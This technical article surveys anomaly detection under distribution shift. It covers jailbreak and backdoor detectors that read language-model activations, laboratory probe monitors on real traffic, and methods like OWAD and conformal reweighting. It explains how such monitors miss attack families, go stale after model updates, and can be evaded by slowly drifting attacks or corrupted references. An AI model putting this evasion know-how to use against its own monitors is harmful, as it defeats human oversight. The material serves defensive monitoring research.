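| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 30.4% | 75.4% | 35.0% |
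| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 26.0% | 74.4% | 41.0% |

Detection rates were higher at the Dolly threshold because it was too loose, flagging up to six times as many ordinary prompts as intended. For HiddenDetect on Mistral, however, the Dolly threshold was too strict, and recalibrating it raised the detection rate from 3.7% to 9.4%.

Even 5% is a high false-positive rate for a service where attacks are rare, so Tehabsim and colleagues repeated the test with a 1% target. The linear probe on Llama-3 then caught the most attacks of any internal detector, 41.6% on average. MTK on the same model caught 17.4%, although it had the highest average AUROC, 0.962.

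For some attack families, AUROC was high but detection was very low. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for SAA but caught only 0.2% of its prompts at a target false-positive rate of 5%. This can happen when a family's scores are close together. If every attack in a family scored higher than exactly 92% of benign prompts, the AUROC would be 0.92, but a threshold at the 95th percentile of benign scores would miss them all. A small error in the threshold can therefore make the difference between catching most of a family and catching almost none of it. On Llama-2, MTK's detection rate for SAA rose from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%.

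The released SAA prompts all contain the same underlying request, so this result might have been specific to that request. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built 850 prompts of the same type with different requests. MTK caught 11% of them on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna, but nearly all on Mistral. In 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, at least one family with 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of 0.85 or higher but a detection rate below 20%. This was still true of nine combinations when SAA was excluded.

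These figures come from tests on models older and much smaller than those now in wide use, with attackers who submitted published prompts without adapting them to the detector. An attacker who adapted them could evade detection more often. The averages give a family of 19 prompts the same weight as one of 500. They also count attack prompts detected, not harm prevented. In a manual check of 40 responses that an automatic judge had labelled harmful, only three met a stricter standard of usable harm. The tests used adapted versions of GradSafe on three of the four models and of HiddenDetect on all four, so the results do not show which of the original methods is best.

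### Changing the reference prompts

MTK draws its reference prompts at random, so Tehabsim and colleagues repeated the test with different draws. On Mistral, the detection rate for SAA ranged from 0% to 100%, even when they changed only the reference prompts and kept the test prompts and the isolation forest's random settings fixed. Among 50 draws, MTK's published settings gave the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on Llama-2. The differences between draws did not always exceed the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts, so the reference set is not necessarily the main source of variation.

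Tehabsim and colleagues obtained stronger evidence from a controlled experiment. They replaced 200 of the 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA, none of which appeared in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. After each replacement, they refitted the isolation forest and recalibrated the threshold to 5%. Each cell of the table gives the detection rate for SAA, followed by the average rate for the other 11 families.

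| Reference set | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4% / 61% | 0.2% / 79% | 44% / 47% | 1% / 56% |
| 200 ordinary replacements | 0% / 56% | 0.2% / 79% | 36% / 42% | 1% / 56% |
| 200 replacements resembling SAA | 71% / 56% | 100% / 73% | 32% / 10% | 100% / 49% |

On Llama-3, the new reference prompts raised the detection rate for SAA from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other families fell by six percentage points. On Vicuna, detection of SAA also rose and detection of the other families fell. On Llama-2, detection of the other families fell about as much with the ordinary replacements, so the drop there may have nothing to do with SAA. On Mistral, the new prompts lowered detection of SAA slightly and of the other families by more than three quarters.

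Adding examples of a known attack is a form of supervision, and it helps only with attacks that the operator has already seen. Its effect on the distance-from-normal step is also hard to predict, because the new reference prompts change r for benign prompts as well as for attacks. This changes the pattern from which the isolation forest measures departures.

Three malformed entries in the reference data, all from one source of malicious prompts, often ranked close to SAA prompts on Llama-2. The AUROC for SAA tended to be higher when a draw contained more of these entries (a rank correlation of 0.83 over 50 draws), and replacing them with ordinary malicious prompts lowered the AUROC. Some of MTK's apparent success at ranking these attacks therefore came from formatting errors.

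### Looking for unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the distance-from-normal idea to the causes of a model's output. According to *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, the aim is to flag outputs that a model produces "for unusual reasons" compared with its behaviour on a trusted set of inputs. The trusted set serves as the ambient data. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) explains that this approach is appealing because the detector only has to detect that an unusual mechanism is active, which doesn't require a full understanding of how the model works.

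Ideally, such a detector would not flag harmless inputs from outside the trusted set, provided that the model handled them in the usual way. The non-profit research group EleutherAI tested something close to this on "quirky" models, which were trained to behave in two different ways, labelled Alice and Bob. EleutherAI trained the detectors only on easy examples, then tested whether they could tell the two behaviours apart on hard ones. Its *MAD research update* reports that a simple technique reached an average AUROC of 0.95 despite this shift.

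The result shows that the ranking survived the change from easy to hard examples, but not that a threshold would have.

Later results were less consistent. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many combinations of internal features and scoring rules. Some distinguished anomalous from normal cases very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks, and they thought the approach might suit only low-stakes uses. Tehabsim and colleagues found similarly uneven coverage across attack families, although they studied quite different models and anomalies.

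*Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, also from EleutherAI, describes new methods that estimate how parts of the model contribute to its output. These did not consistently outperform methods that use only activations. Scoring whole batches of test data worked better than scoring one item at a time, but pooling observations can also magnify a harmless shift, as averaging did in the sensor example.

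*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a method that estimates how strongly a model's behaviour on a new input is coupled to its behaviour on a small reference set. The method does this by observing how the two vary together when the model's parameters change slightly. The paper reports an average score of 0.93 on a benchmark of backdoors in image models, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. The next best method scored 0.83. The new method also improved on earlier ones for several kinds of backdoor in language models.

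Preliminary evidence suggests that the same score can detect inputs from outside the training distribution. This is an advantage in a general-purpose alarm, but an operator who wants to flag only unusual mechanisms may get false alarms whenever users do something harmless that is missing from the reference set.

### Laboratories' reports on real traffic

The monitors that AI companies describe in their reports are mostly supervised, but their thresholds depend on benign data. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two earlier Anthropic systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On production traffic, the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. Both systems used separate language models to read text and did not read internal activations, so these figures are evidence only about threshold calibration.

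Anthropic's newest system in the report uses activations. A linear probe checks every exchange, and a separate language model is run on those that the probe selects. In a month-long trial on production traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second model. The whole system flagged 0.05% of traffic, or fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges that the probe sent on. The probe's threshold can be lenient because an alarm from the probe uses some computing time instead of interrupting a user.

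The false alarm rate for a particular group of users can differ greatly from the overall rate. In a separate comparison, Cunningham and colleagues set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations and found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. A laboratory chemist could therefore see many more false alarms than the average user.

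*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed breakdown. Reflection AI, where the researchers work, trained a probe on more than a million labelled pieces of conversation to detect misuse of its Beam model for cyberattacks. The researchers chose thresholds that flag at most 1% or 5% of benign conversations in a validation set, then kept those thresholds fixed. The table gives the share of benign conversations flagged in each source of test data.

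| Source of benign conversations | 1% threshold | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat, real coding sessions | 0.09% | 0.56% |
| Synthetic conversations | 0.21% | 2.48% |
| Deployment data | 1.32% | 6.93% |
| Handshake, a data vendor | 3.61% | 9.64% |
| Gray Swan, a security company | 1.75% | 19.30% |

The Gray Swan figure at the 5% threshold has a standard error of almost nine percentage points. Even without that figure, the rates at that threshold differ by a factor of 17. The probe flagged 5.44% of the whole test set, which is close to its target only because the test set mixes the last four sources in about the same proportions as the validation set.

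Tehabsim and colleagues' detectors flagged far more real users than intended, unlike those in the company reports. Both results make sense if the important factor is whether the calibration prompts are easier or harder to recognise as benign than the traffic. Dolly's tidy instructions are easier to recognise as benign than real users' prompts, so detectors calibrated on them flag more real users than intended. Alfano and colleagues calibrated on deliberately difficult benign conversations, many of them about computer security, so ordinary coding sessions produced few alarms. WildChat may likewise contain more borderline material than Anthropic's traffic.

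Reported detection rates for attacks vary more. At the 1% threshold, Reflection AI's probe detected 80% of harmful conversations in its test set, about twice the best average in Tehabsim and colleagues' study. It was trained on a far larger labelled collection that included deployment data, and tested on data from the same sources. Its detection rate still varied by source, from 92% of harmful conversations in synthetic data to 73% in deployment data. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* reports that probes for a different task, recognising high-stakes conversations, caught about 43% of cases at a false-positive rate of 1%.

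Supervised monitors also need representative training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, concludes that robustness to changes in the data remains a difficult problem for probes and for language models used as classifiers. For example, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), a standard probe trained on short inputs missed 99% of attacks in long ones, and the Google DeepMind researchers redesigned the probe in response.

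### A new model under an old threshold

A monitor that reads activations can also go out of date when the developer updates the language model, even if users behave exactly as before, because the same prompt then produces different activations. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect by replacing the model while keeping the prompts, a linear probe and its 1% threshold fixed. They made 18 comparisons using 16 updates of publicly available models.

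The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons. In the other nine, it at least doubled in two and fell to half or less in one. The largest increase across all 18 was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The two groups differed in both the kind of update and the format of the prompts, so comparing them does not show which kind of update is riskier. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in every comparison.

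A uniform shift in the scores would have this effect. If benign scores follow a Gaussian distribution, raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations increases the false-positive rate from 1% to about 15% without changing the ranking.

Real updates also change the spread of the scores. Shire and Kim found that the new average and standard deviation together accounted for the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases, and in 17 of the 22 where the rate had clearly changed. A new threshold can correct for such simple changes. Choosing one by scoring stored benign prompts with the updated model brought the rate back to its target in all nine of the first comparisons, without any new labels. This works as long as the stored prompts still resemble what users type.

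## Noticing and correcting a shift after deployment

When anomaly scores rise, the operator may not be able to tell from the scores alone whether normal behaviour has changed or an attack is under way. For example, the sensor whose ambient readings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 could start reading 2 higher either because the weather has warmed or because an attacker is adding 2 to every reading. The readings follow the same distribution in both cases, so every score, threshold and statistical test computed from them behaves the same way. If 95% of such changes are harmless, the probability that this one is harmless stays at 95% however many readings the operator collects.

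A slow attack can imitate a seasonal change in the same way, by adding 0.01 a day to the readings for 200 days. Han and colleagues state in a presentation of their work that a normality shift and a real anomaly are indistinguishable without true labels. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the readings, such as a thermometer measurement, a record of software updates or an inspection of the device.

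### Testing whether the scores have changed

OWAD (Open-World Anomaly Detection), published by Han and colleagues in 2023, checks for a shift, picks observations for a person to label, and updates the detector. It starts from two sets of detector outputs, an old one from observations known to be normal and a new one without labels.

OWAD first calibrates the detector's outputs, replacing each one with its percentile among the old normal outputs. For example, outputs of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 become 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The conversion uses isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases, so observations keep their ranking.

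Calibration helps the next step, which counts outputs in bins, although it adds no information. The raw outputs of security detectors often fall in a narrow range, such as 0.9 to 1, so a few bins hold nearly all of them. Calibration spreads the old outputs evenly over all the bins.

OWAD then compares the two histograms using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(b) log[P(b)/Q(b)],

where P(b) and Q(b) are the shares of new and old outputs in bin b. To judge whether D is larger than chance would produce, a permutation test pools all the outputs, deals them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and computes D again. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of random deals with a divergence at least as large as the real one. Suppose the old outputs fall evenly into four bins, while the new ones split 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. D is then about 0.11. With 20 observations in each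 set, chance alone produces a difference this large roughly half the time. With 100 in each set, it does so about 1% of the time.

In each of two datasets, Kyoto honeypot traffic and the BGL supercomputer logs, Han and colleagues compared two periods that they regarded as different. With raw outputs, the test missed the shift in both datasets (p = 0.13 and 0.06), but with calibrated outputs it detected both shifts. They tried only one shifted and one unshifted comparison per dataset, so these results do not give an error rate. The random splits also assume that the observations are exchangeable. Neighbouring log entries are not exchangeable, so the test can report shifts too readily.

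A test on scores also misses any shift that leaves their distribution unchanged. If the sensor's mean has settled at 1 and then moves to −1, the score |x| has the same distribution before and after, but the detection rate for an attack that adds 3 falls from 92% to 28%. Comparing the readings would reveal the change, but Han and colleagues consider this intractable when each observation has many features.

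For continuous monitoring, Hennhöfer and colleagues describe conformal martingales, which work like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The stake starts at 1, and each new conformal p-value p multiplies it by

εp^(ε−1),

where ε is a setting between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, while a p-value of 1 halves it. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the probability that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row would take it from 1 to 125.

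The 1% bound requires each p-value to be valid given the earlier ones. A fixed calibration set does not ensure this, because all the p-values share its sampling error. This version of the bet also grows only when p-values are small, so it does not detect when a system becomes steadier.

In their demonstration, Hennhöfer and colleagues processed 2,000 observations and increased the share of anomalies from 0% to 100% over the second half. The martingale raised an alarm, as intended. A harmless new activity with the same scores would have raised the same alarm. In this case, an operator who retrained on recent data after every alarm would have trained the detector on anomalies. Hennhöfer and colleagues treat the response to an alarm as a separate decision.

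### Choosing what a person should label

If OWAD finds a shift, its third step looks for the observations that best explain it. It gives every old and new observation a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to minimise three quantities together. One is the divergence between the new histogram and a histogram rebuilt from the weighted observations. Another is a cost that grows with each old observation dropped and each new one selected, because only new observations need labelling. The last is a penalty for weights that are neither close to 0 nor close to 1. (The published formula for this penalty has the wrong sign, and would favour weights of 0.5 if someone implemented it as printed.)

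In a simplified example with five old and five new observations, OWAD keeps three of the old ones and selects two of the new ones, so a person labels only those two. OWAD also selects any new observation whose output lies outside the old range. The person removes any attacks from the selected observations. The old observations that OWAD drops show which behaviour has disappeared.

The fourth step updates the detector with the remaining observations. Training a neural network only on new data can erase what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. OWAD therefore minimises

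L(θ*) + λ Σ Ωᵢ(θ*ᵢ − θᵢ)²,

where L is the detector's usual training loss, θᵢ and θ*ᵢ are the old and new values of parameter i, and λ sets the strength of the protection. The importance Ωᵢ measures how strongly the parameter affects the outputs for old observations, each multiplied by its weight from the third step. Parameters that matter to behaviour that is still normal are expensive to change. Parameters that matter only to behaviour that has disappeared can change freely.

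With this procedure, the detector learns an attack as normal only if the person labels it normal. A person could easily mislabel a slow attack whose individual log entries look ordinary. Han and colleagues left OWAD's robustness to wrong labels and deliberate manipulation for future work.

### OWAD's results

Han and colleagues tested OWAD on the Kyoto traffic, the BGL logs and 58 days of logins at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The table shows the log results after one update in the first test period. Each method could use labels for at most 30% of the new data. "Retraining" means training on the old data together with the newly labelled data. UNLEARN learns from the detector's mistakes while protecting important parameters, and TRANSCENDENT selects new observations with low conformal p-values.

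| Method | False alarms, period 1 | Missed anomalies, period 1 | False alarms, period 3 | Missed anomalies, period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 2,404 | 135 | 6,585 | 39 |
| Retraining | 2,238 | 233 | 6,213 | 28 |
| UNLEARN | 3,350 | 105 | 7,369 | 26 |
| TRANSCENDENT | 1,508 | 552 | 3,237 | 106 |
| OWAD | 1,491 | 120 | 2,519 | 35 |

OWAD cut false alarms by 38% in the first period and by 62% in the third, and missed slightly fewer anomalies than the old detector. In the first period, no other method reduced both kinds of error. In the third, retraining also reduced both, contrary to what Han and colleagues write, but it cut false alarms by much less. OWAD raised the F1 score for the first period from 0.74 to 0.82. In another comparison, Han and colleagues report 0.89 for OWAD on what appears to be the same test, so small differences between methods may not mean much.

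On the Kyoto traffic, OWAD had an AUROC of 0.88 for 2011 and 0.75 for 2013, compared with 0.85 and 0.72 for retraining. When nearly all the new data had labels, some of the other methods did better than OWAD, so its main benefit is that it needs fewer labels. Han and colleagues estimate that a person would still need to label about 5,000 network connections a year for Kyoto. In the BGL logs, many entries are identical, so 30% of them came to fewer than 1,000 entries to label in the first period.

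The trial at the Chinese electricity company covered more than 20 devices for 18 weeks from October 2021, with results reported for three. Two detectors were updated in week 9. By week 18, the updated detectors had raised 154 false alarms on the business platform, compared with 1,678 from the old detector, and 98 on the device with the system update, compared with 3,103.

The test detected no shift on the remaining device, although its false alarms had risen more than fivefold. A test on the whole distribution can easily miss a change in the tail, which is where false alarms come from. Han and colleagues report that a person labelled about 200 log entries in half an hour, but this figure is for the device with no detected shift, so the labelling effort for the other two devices is unclear. The trial did not compare OWAD with plain retraining. It also counted only false alarms, so the drop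 in false alarms could also mean that the updated detectors had stopped detecting attacks.

### Updating without human labels

*Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi, 2025) uses much of OWAD's procedure but replaces the person with pseudo-labels, which the model assigns. Its autoencoder learns from labelled normal traffic and labelled attacks, so it is not a distance-from-normal detector. The method measures how similar each observation is to the average normal one and fits one Gaussian to the similarities of normal traffic and another to those of attacks. It then labels each new observation by whichever Gaussian makes its similarity more likely.

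To limit forgetting, Mousavipour and colleagues use distillation, in which a copy of the model is trained on new data but kept close to the old version. Their copy has to preserve the similarity that the old model assigned to each pair of observations. They report F1 scores up to 11.72% better than OWAD's. They gave OWAD its best threshold, but their model had been trained on labelled attacks and OWAD's had not, so the comparison does not isolate the value of their update.

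In one of their tests, a model is trained on traffic from 2017 and adapted to traffic from 2019. The 2019 data contained so little normal traffic that they generated more, and 98% of the normal records are synthetic. They say they balanced the data before splitting it into adaptation and test sets. If so, synthetic test records may closely resemble records the model had already adapted to.

Pseudo-labels can reinforce the model's own mistakes. If an attack resembles normal traffic, the model labels it normal, and the update moves it closer to the normal average. If a harmless new service looks unlike any earlier traffic, the model labels it an attack, and the update moves it further from that average.

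Test-time adaptation updates a detector on the unlabelled data it is currently testing. *When Normality Shifts* (2026) proposes a risk-aware form of this for tabular data. A simple precaution in any such method is to learn only from observations that the detector classifies as normal, but whether observations pass this filter depends on the size of the change, whatever its cause. Suppose the sensor's detector recomputes its mean from readings with a score of at most 2.576. If the mean of the readings shifts to 2, about 72% of them pass, and those that pass average 1.53. Repeating the update brings the detector's mean close to 2, whether the cause was warm weather or an attacker. If the mean of the readings jumps to 10 instead, practically none pass, and the detector never adapts, even if the change is harmless.

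Dragoi and colleagues tried a basic form of distillation on the Kyoto traffic, and it improved on ordinary training by up to 3% on average. This gain is small compared with the losses they measured on the same data. Retraining on recent Kyoto records without labels would be especially risky, because almost nine in ten records are anomalies.

### Reweighting the calibration data

A less drastic correction is possible under covariate shift, when the distribution of observations changes but the same observations still count as normal. The operator can leave the score alone and give more weight to calibration observations that have become more common. The weight is the likelihood ratio

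w(x) = q(x)/p(x),

where p and q are the probability densities of normal observations before and after the shift. With these weights, the conformal p-value becomes

p_w(x) = [w(x) + Σ w(xᵢ)·1{sᵢ ≥ s(x)}] / [w(x) + Σ w(xᵢ)],

where sᵢ is the score of calibration observation xᵢ, and 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary p-value.

To illustrate the method, suppose there are 10,000 calibration scores for the earlier example of a car that idles for 90% of the recordings and drives on a motorway for 10%, and the proportions then swap.

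| Activity | Old share | New share | Weight | Calibration scores | Scores above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idling | 90% | 10% | 1/9 | 9,000 | 45 |
| Motorway | 10% | 90% | 9 | 1,000 | 55 |

Without weights, 100 of the 10,000 scores exceed the threshold, which is the nominal 1%. With weights, the 45 idling scores and 55 motorway scores above the threshold count for 45/9 + 55 × 9 = 500 out of a total of 10,000, so the true false-positive rate after the swap is 5%. The operator can now raise the threshold until the weighted share is 1%, for instance when nine idling scores and 11 motorway scores exceed it.

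Weighting makes the calibration data less informative, because a few motorway scores now determine most of the result. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²,

which is about 1,233 here instead of 10,000. The lowest p-value that a motorway reading can get also rises, from 0.0001 to 0.0009. A detector with a nominal rate of 0.05% could therefore never flag anything on the motorway.

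The effective sample size is only a rough guide to how many anomalies a detector will find. Hennhöfer and Preisach simulated two situations with identical weights and score distributions but different relationships between the weights and the scores. On average, the detector found 17% of the anomalies in one situation and 23% in the other.

### A condition that nobody recorded

Reweighting cannot correct for a condition that is missing from the calibration data. If the car starts towing a trailer, which never happened during the recordings, the old density for towing is zero, so the likelihood ratio would require division by zero. Changing the weights for idling and motorway driving cannot make up for the missing towing scores.

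A condition that is almost missing from the old data causes similar trouble. Hennhöfer and Preisach simulated a condition that made up 5% of the new data but only 0.05% of the old. A set of 500 calibration observations had a 78% chance of containing no example of it. The old and new distributions still overlapped by 95%, so a high overlap does not guarantee that the calibration data cover every condition.

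### What reweighting costs in practice

Hennhöfer and Preisach also measured how many anomalies detectors miss because of weighting, even when the weights are exactly right. In a simulation where the old and new distributions overlapped by half, they limited the expected share of alarms that are false to 10%. With 1,000 calibration observations, detectors found 23% of the anomalies using weighted old data and 56% using data from the new conditions. With 5,000, they found 45% and 61%. Recording new normal data is therefore better than reweighting old data, if the operator can confirm that the recordings contain no attack.

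The same trade-off appeared in 24 combinations of real datasets and detectors under a strong artificial shift. Without weights, the median share of false alarms was about 25%, above the 10% target, and detectors found 31% of the anomalies. With the correct weights, the share of false alarms fell to about 5%, but detectors found only 11% of the anomalies.

In practice the operator has to estimate the weights. One method trains a classifier to distinguish old observations from new ones. If the training set has equal numbers of each and the classifier estimates the probability that x is new as e(x), the estimated weight is e(x)/[1 − e(x)]. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, estimated the weights well when the shift depended on one feature but failed when it depended on the product of two features, even with more training data. Hennhöfer and Preisach note that an operator cannot tell these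 two cases apart without the true weights.

Very large weights can make detection almost impossible, but capping them can lead to many false alarms. In one simulation, capping every weight at 1 raised the detection rate from 2% to 88%, but it did so by removing most of the correction for the shift, and about 74% of the alarms were then false.

Reweighting needs no labelled attacks, but it needs a sample of new normal behaviour. If that sample contains attacks, reweighting can treat them as a change in normal behaviour. Suppose the car's driving has not changed and 10% of the new sample consists of attack readings that look like motorway driving. The motorway share appears to rise from 10% to 19%, so motorway scores get a weight of 1.9 and idling scores 0.9. These weights raise the estimated false-positive rate from 1% to 1.45%, and the operator raises the threshold because of the attack.

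### Refreshing the reference

The simplest remedy for an outdated model of normal behaviour is to rebuild it from recent data. *RankShift* offers a clear case, because its reference is just a list of how often each kind of event normally occurs. Its score for a time window is

s = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²/qᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of events of type i in the window and qᵢ is their share in the reference. On the BGL logs, the AUROC was 0.923 when the reference came from a random part of the log. It was 0.699 when the first half of the log served as the reference for the second.

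The age of the reference probably explains much of this gap, but the two tests also covered different windows. The choice of score matters too. An autoencoder trained on the first half had an AUROC of 0.864 on the same second half. The *RankShift* score may degrade more because it divides by qᵢ, so a harmless event that was rare in the first half and common in the second adds a very large term.

In a separate experiment, both the reference and the calibration data came from attack-free windows in the second half. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, the actual rate was 3.8%, and the detector caught 76% of the anomalous windows. This experiment used labels to exclude anomalous windows from the new reference. An operator would need a person or another trustworthy source to identify those windows.

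Without that check, a refresh can hide an attack. Suppose one address normally accounts for 2% of failed logins, and an attacker guessing passwords raises its share to 30%. Its term in the score is 0.28²/0.02, or 3.92. If the operator builds a new reference from equal parts of old data and data recorded during the attack, the expected share becomes 16% and the term falls to 0.14²/0.16, or 0.12. If the new reference comes entirely from data recorded during the attack, the term falls to zero. Examining the individual terms before the refresh can help the operator catch the mistake, because they show which address caused the change.

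### Scoring against recent behaviour

A detector can also refresh its reference continuously, without labels, by comparing each reading with a moving average r of earlier ones:

rₜ = rₜ₋₁ + λ(xₜ − rₜ₋₁).

The setting λ determines how fast the reference follows the readings. The jump detector from the car experiment is the extreme case, λ = 1, in which the reference is the previous reading.

With λ = 0.01, a sudden harmless rise of five standard deviations causes alarms at first, but after about 160 readings the gap between the readings and the reference has shrunk to one standard deviation. The reference adapts equally fast to an attack that adds the same amount to the readings. When the attack stops, the true readings are far from the new reference, so the detector flags them.

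As with the jump detector, an attacker can avoid the initial alarms by moving the readings slowly. If each reading moves by 0.001 standard deviations, the reference trails behind by only 0.1 standard deviations on average, which hardly changes the alarm rate. After 10,000 readings, the attacker has moved them by ten standard deviations. A smaller λ makes the reference harder to shift this way, but it also prolongs the false alarms after a harmless change.

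Keeping the last reference that a person approved gives some protection, because the operator can track how far the moving reference has moved from it and investigate when the distance becomes large. In this example, the distance grows to about ten standard deviations, although the moving detector flagged none of the readings. A change of season can produce the same distance, so a large distance shows only that someone should look for the cause.

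### Conditioning on the operating state

Some shifts need no update if the detector treats each operating state separately. In the car example, the operator could set one threshold from the 9,000 idling scores and another from the 1,000 motorway scores, each with a nominal rate of 1%. The overall rate would then stay at 1% whatever the proportions of idling and motorway driving, without any likelihood ratios. However, this method corrects only for changes in how often known states occur, not for changes within a state.

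This remedy needs labels for the states but not for attacks. Because the detector does not learn from new data, it cannot gradually learn to treat an attack as normal, but it still depends on a report of the state that an attacker cannot falsify. A state that nobody recorded, such as towing a trailer, has no threshold. If a trustworthy sensor reports the trailer, the detector can mark readings taken while towing as outside its training data and leave them to another check. Adding towing to the model requires a recording that someone has reason to believe is free of attacks.
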